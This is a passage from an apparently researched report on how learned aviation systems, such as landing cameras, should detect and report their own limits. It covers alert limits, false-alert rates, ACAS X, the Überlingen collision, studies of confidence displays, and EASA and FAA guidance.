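| 45 metres | 3 metres | The system is unavailable, although its position is accurate |

The permitted risk limits how often the third case may occur. A separate requirement, called continuity, limits interruptions, including unnecessary ones. For LPV-200, the chance of losing guidance must not exceed 8 in a million in any 15 seconds, whatever the cause. Over a three-minute approach, that comes to about one in 10,000. Without this requirement, a designer could meet the safety target by declaring the system unavailable at the slightest doubt.

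Alert limits also vary with the phase of flight. In a table from Navipedia, the limits for some en-route flying are an error of up to four nautical miles and a delay of five minutes. For the most demanding approach in the table, the vertical limit is 10 to 15 metres and the delay is six seconds. An uncertainty of 100 metres would therefore need no alert in cruise but would rule out satellite guidance for that landing.

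The six seconds cover only the time before the alert appears, and the crew then needs more time to respond. An airliner descending at 700 feet per minute loses 70 feet in those six seconds and more while the pilots react.

### Where a camera does not fit the model

A landing camera also estimates a position, so a protection level and an alert limit make sense for it. Bruvik and colleagues calculated that with only the runway's four corners, the bound at one kilometre is more than ten times the 40 metres that LPV-200 allows horizontally. Using 30 points brings it within the limit. However, they allowed a risk of one in 100,000, 50 times the LPV-200 figure, and a stricter target would make the bound larger.

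Pilots can often find out before an approach whether satellite guidance will be good enough. When a receiver checks its own signals, its protection level depends on the satellites' positions and usual errors, not on its current measurements. A camera's protection level grows in proportion to the network's predicted uncertainty, which depends on what the camera sees. A fog bank could make the protection level jump halfway down the approach. But the network's uncertainty does not always rise in fog, so the protection level could also stay low while the true error grew, and the crew would get no alert.

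Both systems have trouble with faults that affect many measurements at once, which satellite engineers call "wide faults". A wide fault can shift all the measurements from one constellation, such as GPS, in a way that still fits a single position, so a consistency check finds nothing wrong. According to *Advanced RAIM*, engineers have observed two such faults in GLONASS, the Russian constellation. Aircraft can guard against them by using two constellations, because both are very unlikely to have a wide fault at the same time.

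A camera that mistakes a parallel runway for the right one has the same kind of fault. Measuring more points would not help, because they would all come from the wrong runway. A satellite receiver can check one constellation against another, but a camera would need a different kind of instrument to check against. Without fault records for neural networks, any figure for the permitted risk rests on an assumption about how often they fail.

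Some learned systems do not produce a measurement. If software suggests which failure caused a set of alerts, the suggestion is either right or wrong, so there is no distance to compare with an alert limit. The designer then has to weigh the chance of an error against its consequences.

### Ten images a second

A monitor that wrongly flags only one good image in 1,000 may seem reliable. But a camera that takes ten images a second produces 1,800 during a three-minute approach, so the monitor would raise 1.8 false flags per approach on average. If the flags are independent of one another:

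chance of at least one false flag = 1 − 0.999^1,800 ≈ 83%

An alert for every flag would therefore give the crew a false alert on about five approaches in six. That rate is far too high for LPV-200. The algorithm in *Advanced RAIM* may use only half of LPV-200's allowance for interruptions. This limits it to a chance of about one in 21,000 over three minutes. To stay within that limit if every flag ended the camera's guidance, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one image in 37.5 million.

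A simple remedy is to respond only when the monitor flags three images in a row. If false flags were independent of one another, this rule would trigger a false response on about one approach in 560,000. It would delay the response to a real camera failure by only 0.2 seconds, provided the monitor flagged every image after the failure.

But images taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so whatever causes one false flag is likely to cause another. In the table, the overall rate stays at one flag per 1,000 images, and only the chance that a false flag repeats on the next image varies.

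| Chance that a false flag repeats | Approaches with at least one | Approaches with three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 83% | 0.0002% |
| 50% | 59% | 20% |
| 90% | 16% | 14% |

When flags tend to repeat, they affect fewer approaches, but most runs of flags are long enough to meet the three-in-a-row rule. In the bottom row, the rule removes hardly any false alerts. Developers therefore need to measure false alerts over whole approaches, because the rate per image does not show how flags cluster.

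The rule also makes real failures harder to catch. Each of the three monitors that Dario and colleagues tested rejected only about a fifth of wrong outputs. If such a monitor had an independent 20% chance of flagging each bad image, three flags in a row would take 155 images on average, or more than 15 seconds, well over the six seconds allowed for LPV-200.

This monitor would work better if it responded to three flags within any ten images. It would then respond within the first second of a failure 32% of the time, compared with 5% if it required three flags in a row. If the flags are independent, it would give a false alert on about one approach in 15,000. Designers can also use different counts for different responses. The system might discard an image after one flag, switch to the fallback after three, and alert the crew only if the switch affects them.

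### An alert for test pilots

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* sets an alert threshold directly from the share of dangerous cases the user is willing to miss. Test pilots fly demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour engineers only partly understand, and must break off before the aircraft exceeds its limits.

The researchers simulated a manoeuvre in which the pilot applies rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. They varied the aircraft's properties at random and counted a flight as unsafe if its sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g, half the acceleration of gravity. They continued until they had 50 unsafe flights and many safe ones. The monitor then worked in four steps.

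1. It used the last three readings, taken 0.05 seconds apart, to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead.
2. It compared that prediction with the most similar unsafe example and the most similar safe one.
3. It turned the result into a number between 0 and 1, called a conformal p-value. This is roughly the share of the unsafe examples that had looked at least as safe as the current flight.
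4. It issued an alert if the p-value reached the chosen miss rate. With a miss rate of 10%, for example, the alert came at 0.1.

As with conformal prediction generally, the limit on missed unsafe flights holds only on average and only if new flights resemble the simulated ones. With 50 unsafe examples, the lowest useful limit on the miss rate is 1 in 51, or about 2%.

The researchers built the monitor from ten different sets of examples and tested it on 500 simulated flights. Its miss rate stayed within the chosen limit. The guarantee does not cover false alerts, and the paper plots their rate but gives no numbers. A simpler score, based on the predicted sideways acceleration, separated safe from unsafe flights better. The general method is therefore most useful where nobody can write the safety limit as a formula.

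The researchers propose that the pilot watch the p-value during the flight, but the pilot would find it easy to misread. A value of 0.4 does not mean a 40% chance of exceeding the limit, and the actual chance could be far lower if unsafe flights are rare.

A more basic problem is that the alert comes only a quarter of a second before the limit. TCAS allows pilots five seconds to respond to its first instruction. A test pilot who is ready to break off will be faster, but must still notice the alert and move the controls, and the aircraft must then respond. No pilots took part in the study. A monitor that gives so little warning would be better suited to triggering an automatic recovery than to alerting a person.

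### ACAS X and the cost of an alert

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, includes a penalty for alerting in its calculations. Both systems give two kinds of alert. A traffic alert helps the pilots find the other aircraft. A resolution advisory instructs them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. Because it often requires immediate action, a resolution advisory is closer to a warning than to an advisory in the usual three-level scheme.

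TCAS uses hand-written rules that assume both aircraft will keep flying as they are, and gives an instruction if they would pass too close too soon. This produces many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace, where aircraft routinely pass close together under normal procedures. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that over 80% of recorded TCAS alerts in the United States occurred during normal operations.

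ACAS X replaces the rules with a large table of penalties. For vertical instructions, each entry covers one combination of the two aircraft's height difference, their vertical speeds, the previous instruction and the time until they are close horizontally. Engineers assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller ones to giving, strengthening or reversing an instruction.

A computer fills in the table by working backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest, because the outcome at that moment is known. It calculates the average penalty for each possible instruction one step earlier, allowing for random movements by the other aircraft and delays in the pilot's response. It then repeats the calculation for the step before that, and so on.

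This can favour waiting. In an invented encounter, an instruction carries a penalty of 100 points, and if the pilots wait a few seconds, the other aircraft will turn out to be no threat nine times in ten.

| Choice | Instructions per 100 encounters | Collision risk | Total cost if a collision costs 1 million | Total cost if a collision costs 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never alert | 0 | 1 in 5,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
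| Alert now | 100 | 1 in 50,000 | 120 | 300 |
| Wait, then alert if needed | 10 | 1 in 25,000 | 50 | 410 |

Waiting is best with the lower collision cost, although it doubles the risk of collision compared with alerting at once, while alerting at once is better with the higher cost. The computer finds the lowest-cost choice, but people decide how many unnecessary alerts are worth accepting to prevent a collision.

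Waiting is sometimes safer, too. Katz and colleagues describe two aircraft at nearly the same height, where it is better to wait until it is clear whether the other aircraft will pass above or below. An instruction given too early could send the pilots the wrong way.

ACAS X also accounts for uncertainty about where the other aircraft is. It considers several possible positions, weights each by its probability, and chooses the instruction with the lowest average penalty. The uncertainty affects what the pilots hear and when, but it doesn't produce a separate alert.

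Simulations have found that ACAS X performs better than TCAS, but they differ on how much better. They include *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) and EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), which used encounters modelled on European radar data.

| Study | Safety gain over TCAS | Reduction in alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Holland and colleagues | 59% | 59% (50% in one passage) |
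| *Adaptive Stress Testing* | 17 to 54% | 52% |
| EUROCONTROL | 16 to 24% | About 60% |

The studies used different versions of ACAS X and different sets of encounters, which probably explains much of the variation in their safety results. Fewer alerts did not mean less protection overall. EUROCONTROL also found a safety gain of about 47% when one of the two pilots ignored the instruction.

ACAS X also had drawbacks. It gave an instruction in 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. The encounters without an instruction involved aircraft converging very slowly, and the simulations showed no harm to safety. When only one aircraft had the system, ACAS X also failed more often to give a traffic alert at least five seconds before an instruction, in 104 cases compared with 71 for TCAS. EUROCONTROL recommended that pilots' training mention both differences.

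If the penalties leave something out, the system can give bad instructions. In one simulated encounter, an early version of ACAS X reversed its instruction ten times in 21 seconds and still did not resolve the conflict. Engineers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. After nine rounds of adjustments over 15 months, ACAS X reversed its instructions about two-thirds less often than TCAS.

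A computer calculates ACAS X's table from an explicit model of how aircraft and pilots behave, so ACAS X is not a learned system. Engineers can look up any entry in the table. *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, makes ACAS X an alternative to the current version of TCAS.

A designer could use the same kind of calculation to decide when a camera's uncertainty should trigger an alert. The consequences to weigh might include an unnecessary go-around, a distraction during landing and a touchdown beside the runway. The designer would also need the probability that a flagged position was wrong, which is hard to estimate for conditions the developers have not tested.

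### When the monitor itself fails

In a dark and quiet cockpit, the crew takes the absence of an alert to mean that the monitor is working and has found no problem, so the cockpit must look different if the monitor stops. Air France 447's stall warning was silent both when it detected no stall and when it had stopped working.

A good starting point is to stop using the camera whenever its monitor is unavailable. The message should still tell the crew whether the monitor has failed or the position is too uncertain. A failed monitor will probably not recover during the flight, so the crew should plan to land without the camera. If fog has made the position uncertain, the camera may become usable again when the fog clears.

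*Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026) separates these questions in a navigation system for city streets. The system first checks whether the protection level is valid and then whether it is below the alert limit. It always outputs normal, warning or alert, and an alert replaces a warning. But "alert" covers both a missing protection level and one that is too large, so a cockpit version would have to show which had occurred.

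Showing one state at a time also helps prevent an alert cascade. When an aircraft enters fog, the network's uncertainty may rise, the monitor may reject the images, and the navigation system may switch to the radio beam. If each step had its own alert, one patch of fog could trigger three alerts. A single message could instead read "camera guidance lost, using radio beam", with the details on another page for crews who want them.

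That message should wait until the switch is complete, which may take a fraction of a second, because what the crew must do depends on whether the switch worked. If the beam is also unavailable, they need a warning to go around instead. If the beam fails later, a new alert must appear, even though the crew already know about the camera.

The camera should stay out of use for a waiting period after the first clear image, or patchy fog could make the message appear and disappear repeatedly. The period could be like the one EASA set for re-engaging the autopilot after Air France 447, though 30 seconds may be too long to be useful on a three-minute approach.

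## Does showing a system's confidence or disagreement help the crew?

When a learned system's confidence drops, its designers can show the crew the confidence level, or only what they can no longer rely on. In experiments, showing the confidence level has sometimes improved people's decisions and sometimes slowed them down. Disagreement between two sources is harder to use, because the crew also have to know which one to follow. Over Überlingen in 2002, one crew followed a controller and another followed their collision-avoidance system, and the two aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

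### What the crew could see

A landing camera that is unsure of the aircraft's position could present its doubt in at least six ways.

| Form | Example | What the crew must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no alert | "Camera unreliable" | Whether to believe the alert |
| Graded alert | Amber for doubtful, red for unusable | What to do at amber |
| Confidence value | "Camera 80%" | Whether 80% is enough |
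| Trend | A line showing confidence over the last minute | Whether it will keep falling |
| Error bounds | A band drawn around the aircraft's position | Whether the aircraft is safe anywhere in the band |
| Lost ability | "No automatic landing" | How or where to land instead |

A percentage looks precise, but it leaves the crew to choose the threshold. Suppose that continuing with a wrong position is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary go-around. The crew should then continue only if:

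probability that the position is right > 50 ÷ (50 + 1) ≈ 98%

A confidence of 80% is therefore a reason to go around, even though it sounds reassuring. Designers can do this calculation in advance, but a pilot at 500 feet has no time for it. Error bounds are easier to judge because the pilot can compare them with something else on the same display. If the error band is 60 metres wide and the runway is 45, the pilot can see that the position isn't accurate enough.

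### Do graded alarms help?

A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, has two or more levels that indicate how likely the hazard is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the idea in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). Participants did a tracking task while deciding whether four numbers on a display came from a "signal" or "no-signal" condition. A simulated monitor indicated how likely a signal was. The graded alarms could help people divide their attention and did not necessarily add to their mental load. But only four people took part, and their decisions about the numbers improved only when the tracking was hard.

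Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from graded alerts in two experiments, each with 12 student pilots. The plain version of their aid gave one alert, such as a voice calling "conflict, conflict", for aircraft predicted to pass too close. The graded version added a milder alert, "traffic, traffic", for borderline cases. In the first experiment, tracking was about 7% worse with the graded alerts. Pilots using them responded to conflicts faster when tracking was easy but more slowly when it was hard. Colcombe's dissertation, which covers four experiments on such alerts, also found that grading them did not offset the harm from extra false alarms.

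One reason may be that the graded system gave pilots an extra level to interpret, but its top-level alerts were only about as likely to be true as plain alerts. According to the published counts, 81% of the top-level alerts in the first experiment were true, compared with 78% of the plain alerts. In the second, the figures were 71% and 72%.

Graded alarms worked better when their levels differed more. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey describe two remedies for the cry-wolf effect: grading the alarms and letting people see the data behind them. They tested both in their simulated chemical plant, where 60 people did arithmetic while deciding which containers to repair. Half had only red alarms. The other half had the same number of alerts, divided into 16 red alarms, 14 of them true, and 52 less reliable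 amber warnings.

| Response | Plain alarms | Graded: red | Graded: amber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, when nobody could check the data | 67% | 99% | 31% |
| Repaired without checking, when people could check | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Checked first, when people could check | 92% | 37% | 92% |

People with graded alarms made fewer wrong decisions about the containers, but only when they could not check the data. When they could check, both groups made few mistakes. People still reported more trust in the graded system, so higher trust did not always mean better decisions. Those with graded alarms also saved time and completed more of the arithmetic, whether or not they could check the data.

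More levels do not necessarily help. In a follow-up study, the group compared four systems that were equally good at telling faulty containers from sound ones. It analysed results from 59 people, who could not check the alarms.

| System | Share of alerts that were true | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| One level, low threshold | 43% | Answered some and ignored others |
| One level, higher threshold | 69% | Answered nearly all |
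| Two levels | 88% and 29% | Answered nearly all at the top level, some at the lower |
| Three levels | 88%, 50% and 18% | Answered nearly all at the top level, ignored most at the lowest |

Half the people with three levels treated the middle one like the top one, and most treated the lowest as no alarm, which turned a complicated alarm back into a yes-or-no one. The plain alarm with the higher threshold gave the best results. It missed more faulty containers than the other systems, but its users let the fewest through because they answered almost every alarm. The plain alarm with a low threshold did worse than the three-level system, but not clearly worse than the two-level system.

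This is good evidence that a plain alarm people believe can work better than a detailed one they have to interpret. But 30% of the containers were faulty, and a miss was no worse than a false alarm. Engine fires are much rarer. Missing one is also worse than a false alarm, and a threshold that strict could miss too many.

### Watching confidence change

The strongest evidence for showing pilots a system's confidence comes from flying in icing conditions. Ice can stall the tail as well as the wing, and a pilot recovers from a tail stall by pulling back, which is the opposite of the response to a wing stall. A pilot who has misjudged where the ice is therefore has to notice the mistake quickly and reverse the response.

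In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a neural-network aid for detecting and handling icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. All of them knew how reliable the aid was overall, and half also had a display of its current confidence and how this had changed over time.

Pilots with the changing display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. A single reliability figure cannot help pilots in this way because it is an average over all conditions.

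In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) make the same case about AI aids in general, arguing that people need to keep adjusting their trust when an aid's performance fluctuates or conflicts with other information.

A confidence display helps only if the confidence falls when the aid is wrong. In the fog at Charlotte, the uncertainty predicted by Airbus's landing network did not consistently rise when the network failed. Displaying that uncertainty could have encouraged a crew to trust a wrong position, and a trend line would have made the misplaced confidence look steady.

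Pilots also have to look at a changing display to benefit from it. A system could take up less of their attention by showing a cue only when a person appears to trust the aid too much or too little. In one test, people who received any kind of cue judged the aid's reliability more accurately than people who received none. But the software would have to infer trust from a pilot's behaviour, and a pilot who ignores an aid may have good reason to.

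### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona at 36,000 feet. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was on a crossing course at the same height. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigator BFU, describes how one controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. The visual conflict alert was unavailable because of work on the radar system. The controller was also trying to arrange another aircraft's landing by telephone, but the line had failed, and he noticed the conflict too late.

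Both aircraft had the collision-avoidance system TCAS.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller begins an instruction to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb, climb", as the crew start to descend | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the crew comply |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
| 22 | Still descending | TCAS: "increase descent" |
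| 13 | Still descending | Crew report their descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | Still descending |

The Tupolev crew had been watching the Boeing on their TCAS display for about a minute and a half when the controller called, and they recognised at once that his instruction conflicted with the TCAS advisory. A copilot sitting behind the two pilots said that TCAS was calling for a climb, and the instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down." The copilot asked, "Descend?" The controller's second call then cut the discussion short.

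The crew's documents were unclear about whether to follow TCAS or the controller. The Tupolev's manual prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS instruction, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions and TCAS as an aid if contact with the controller was lost. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "back-up". The crew had learned about TCAS in a classroom and a parked aircraft, but never in a simulator. The BFU thinks the instructor may not have known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft a complementary instruction.

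The controller also wrongly told them that the Boeing was at 36,000 feet and to their right, when it was to their left and already descending. Russia disagreed with part of BFU's account and argued that the crew could no longer have followed TCAS by then. They were at 35,500 feet and the controller had just told them that the other aircraft was above them, so climbing would have looked more dangerous than descending.

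Either source would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had relied on it. The danger came from each crew following a different one. A later simulation found that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first TCAS instructions accurately. The controller had given the Boeing no instruction, so without TCAS it would have stayed at 36,000 feet, about 1,100 feet above the Tupolev's altitude at the collision (34,890 feet).

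### Which source comes first?

A shared rule is therefore essential, and there are good reasons for it to put TCAS first. The BFU argues that TCAS issues an instruction only when other protections, such as the controller's separation of aircraft, have failed or are not working well enough. Checking with the controller would use up the time left to escape. TCAS also coordinates the two aircraft, whereas the controller did not know what instructions TCAS had given. The controller's radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, so it could not show the Boeing's descent promptly.

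Two Japan Airlines aircraft had nearly collided in the same way in January 2001. One crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend, against TCAS, while the other descended as TCAS instructed. Of the 677 people aboard the two aircraft, 100 were injured. Yet the international rules were still ambiguous when the Überlingen collision happened. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, national regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted them differently.

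ICAO, which sets those rules, now agrees that pilots should follow a TCAS instruction over a controller's, as Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* notes. But the Tupolev's manual gave a ground proximity warning priority over TCAS if both sounded together, since avoiding another aircraft does not help if the pilots then hit the ground.

### When there is no rule

Most disagreements between instruments have no such rule. A message like the 737's "AOA DISAGREE" does not show which sensor is faulty, so without other evidence the crew can only guess.

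Designers may know more than the crew about which source is likely to be wrong. Suppose a landing camera gives a false position on one approach in 1,000 and the airport's radio beam on one in 100,000. If the two disagree, the camera is at fault about 99% of the time:

(1 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 1,000 + 1 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 99%

The message could then read "use radio beam" instead of leaving the crew to choose. But the ranking depends on conditions. On a clear day, the camera may be the better guide if another aircraft on the ground is disturbing the beam. A fixed rule will sometimes pick the wrong source, but it should do so less often than a crew choosing in the time available.

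Sometimes the crew do not need to choose, because one action is safe whichever source is right. In a simulator experiment, 15 two-pilot crews had to decide whether to fly around bad weather, using the aircraft's own radar and images from a network of ground radars. When the two disagreed, the crews trusted their own radar more but still used the ground images. They were generally cautious and often flew around the weather. A detour takes extra fuel and time, but the crew can choose it without knowing which picture is correct. A crew whose camera and radio beam disagree near the ground can usually go around and investigate afterwards. In such cases, the most useful disagreement message would name the safe action.

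The Tupolev crew had no such option. They could not tell by looking out at night whether the Boeing would pass above or below them, and they had 36 seconds from the first TCAS instruction to the collision.

### Should crews see the doubt or only the decision?

Some argue that crews should see a system's uncertainty, because they remain responsible for the flight and may know something the system does not. Others argue that crews should see only decisions and limits, because a busy pilot can't turn a probability into an action. The experiments support parts of both views.

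The main danger of showing only a decision is that the decision may be wrong. Sarter and Schroeder tested this with an earlier icing aid, which gave pilots either a description of the icing (a status display) or an instruction on how to respond (a command display). Both displays improved the pilots' handling when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than with no aid, and the harm was greatest with command displays and in unfamiliar icing. Sarter and Schroeder recommend status displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

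An experiment with eight helicopter pilots supports the same conclusion. One navigation display suggested a single route, while another showed the range of possible routes and left the choice to the pilot. In unusual situations that the displays did not fully account for, pilots with the suggested route found the best solution in 6 of 16 cases. Those with the range of routes found it in 14 of 16, as did those with a basic display that offered no advice. Showing the range did not improve on the basic display in those cases, but it avoided the harm done by suggesting a single route.

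Showing pilots the aircraft's limits can also improve on a basic display. In a NASA simulator, 29 pilots flew approaches with ice on the aircraft, some with standard displays and others with added cues showing how far the ice had reduced the aircraft's safe range of flight. The pilots with these cues had fewer potentially dangerous upsets. A limit, unlike a confidence value, describes what the aircraft can still do, so pilots can use it without judging how far to trust the software.

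Instructions are still the better choice when the crew have only seconds to act and no good evidence of their own. TCAS and ACAS X, for example, give pilots an instruction without showing the uncertainty behind it. When a system offers a diagnosis in cruise, the crew have time to look at the evidence and try another response if the first one fails. A changing confidence display like McGuirl and Sarter's could then be worth the attention it takes, provided that tests show the displayed confidence drops when the aid is wrong.

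Pilots' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a display. The helicopter pilots preferred the display that suggested a single route, especially in the unusual situations where it led them to worse decisions.

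## What do regulators ask of learned systems that must report their own limits?

By December 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA had adopted binding aviation rules specifically for learned systems. EASA, whose guidance is more detailed than the FAA's, asks manufacturers to monitor a system's operating conditions and confidence, and to tell the crew about unsafe conditions in time for them to act. Neither regulator has said how often such a monitor may raise a false alert.

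### The main documents and their status

EASA set out its expectations in Issue 02 of a concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. EASA says the paper is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance", but the agency can apply its objectives when assessing a particular product. In June 2026, EASA released a draft Issue 03, which adds more autonomous systems and further kinds of AI, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

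EASA has also begun to turn the guidance into formal rules. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA wrote in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the public had three months to comment. The specifications are general, and a second proposal will connect them to existing aviation rules, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

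The FAA published the first version of its roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare it with EASA's approach in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which all have an interest in how machine learning is certified. The paper explains that the roadmap gives principles and that the FAA settles the details with each applicant in an "issue paper".

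Both regulators have taken part in developing a joint industry standard, known as ARP6983 at SAE International and ED-324 at its European counterpart, EUROCAE. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, when the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments on an earlier draft. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

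| Document | Status | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Issue 02 published in 2024, Issue 03 in draft | Not by itself, but EASA can apply it to individual projects |
| EASA proposal 2025-07 | Proposed in November 2025 | Not unless EASA adopts it |
| FAA roadmap | First version published in 2024 | No |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | No, but regulators could accept it as a way to comply |

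EASA and the draft standard both keep learned systems out of the most critical functions for now. Aviation engineers grade each component by how much harm a fault could do, from A for "catastrophic" down through C for "major" and D for "minor". EASA will at first accept systems trained on labelled examples only at level C or below, and those trained without labels only at level D. The limit works only if the manufacturer rates the hazard correctly. Boeing rated a mistaken movement by MCAS as "major", which normally corresponds to level C, so a learned system with the same job and rating could have stayed within the limit.

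### What EASA wants the crew to know

The concept paper asks designers to define a system's operational design domain, which is the range of conditions it is meant to handle. For a landing camera, this might cover the weather, the light and the distance from the runway. One monitor checks whether the aircraft is still within that range, and another checks whether the system's confidence is high enough.

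Two objectives concern what happens when a monitor finds a problem. Under EXP-18, users' training and instructions should include "procedures for handling possible outputs" of both monitors. Under EXP-19, users should receive information about "unsafe AI-based system operating conditions" early enough to correct the situation. Because EXP-19 covers only unsafe conditions, a camera could still discard one doubtful image without alerting anyone.

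EASA also wants systems to explain their outputs, with the amount and timing suited to the situation. A system about to lower the landing gear should alert the crew first, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, explanations should be short or come afterwards, which fits the evidence from collision avoidance.

For systems that pilots talk to, the concept paper describes step by step how to hand over to another means of communication:

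1. The system measures how well it is understanding the crew.
2. If its understanding becomes too poor, it announces that it will stop using speech.
3. It tells the crew what to use instead, such as a screen, and confirms that the replacement is working.
4. It gives them a way to return to speech when conditions improve.

The paper calls simply muting such a system "neither sufficient nor acceptable". Air France 447's stall warning was in effect muted by its own design. These steps apply only to speech, but a landing camera could follow much the same sequence when switching to the airport's radio beam.

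Another objective, EXP-09, is to record when a system departed from its expected behaviour, by how much, and what its inputs and outputs were. The recordings should also show trends over time. They could show how often a learned system's monitor gives false alerts, but only after the system has entered service.

### How the level of AI changes the message

EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how decisions and actions are divided between the system and its user. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0 for software that processes information without a direct user. The examples below come from the 2024 concept paper.

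| Level | Role of the system | Example | What the user needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to what the user can perceive | A display that detects nearby aircraft | What existing cockpit rules require |
| 1B | Helps the user decide | An assistant that suggests a diversion | The reasons for the suggestion |
| 2A | Does agreed tasks under supervision | Setting up the aircraft for landing | What it has decided or done, and why |
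| 2B | Shares a goal and can renegotiate tasks | A virtual co-pilot | Also how it interprets the situation |
| 3A | Acts alone, but a person can step in | Drones with one person managing several | Enough to judge when to step in |
| 3B | Acts without supervision | A fully autonomous flight | Nothing, as there is no user |

The same landing camera could belong to several levels. If it only displays the aircraft's position, it resembles the example for 1A. If it recommends a go-around, it is closer to 1B, and if it steers the aircraft while the pilots supervise, it is closer to 2A.

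EASA sees no need for new kinds of explanation at Level 1A because the crew's job stays the same. That is reasonable for explanations, but warnings about unsafe conditions still matter at Level 1A because a wrong position on a display can mislead pilots even if the system recommends nothing. Most systems may stay at Level 1 for some time. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035.

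At Level 2, users must be able to override the system at any time. But an override does not help a crew who don't know they need it, as the San Francisco crash showed. EASA acknowledges the general problem in its 2026 paper, stating that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

### What the FAA and the joint standard ask

The FAA's roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes once it is in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Like EASA, the FAA will start with learned AI, in functions where an error would do little harm.

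In meetings with industry, the FAA has said it expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence for six characteristics, two of which concern a system's limits. "Behaviour" includes how the system responds to inputs from outside its intended conditions, which the FAA counts as unintended behaviour. "Level of confidence" is a statistical measure of how good an output is. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe confidence as something the applicant demonstrates to the FAA, and they do not mention showing it to pilots. A landing camera could meet a confidence requirement on average and still be overconfident in fog, unless the applicant had to show the result for fog separately.

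The draft joint standard covers how manufacturers select data, then train and test a system. It leaves out human factors, so it does not address how a crew should learn of the system's limits. EUROCAE is drafting a separate report on human factors, but its title describes an "assessment" of concerns rather than requirements.

The committee's 2025 presentation also says that a model in service is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". This makes sense for a program that never changes, but a network that processes camera images can be reliable on a clear morning and wrong in fog an hour later. Approving it only for clear weather would solve the problem if something on board could detect the fog.

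According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA worries that the standard may come too late to support the new European rules. The FAA thinks that it focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished system. This objection is especially relevant to monitors, because only a test of the finished monitor would reveal a weakness like the one that heavy noise exposed in the runway experiments.

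### A neural network that suggests cruising altitudes

A Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude is the clearest example of how a learned system can meet a regulator's demands. It uses a small neural network in place of a calculation that needs much more computing power. Collins and the FAA chose a level D function for this first attempt because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

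Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its intended operating conditions, the data and method used to train it, and test results showing that it met its requirements. The FAA then approved an issue paper explaining how this evidence could satisfy its existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, regard this as proof that existing processes can certify a neural network.

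The example shows less about how a system should report its own limits, because a poor altitude recommendation would usually waste fuel and the crew would have plenty of time to question it. The network also imitates a known calculation, so engineers can compare the two on as many cases as they like before the aircraft flies. They can't do this for a network that finds runways in images, because there is no known calculation to compare it with.

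In Europe, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 summary of its work names no approved airborne system. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 project, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

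### Objections from pilots and manufacturers

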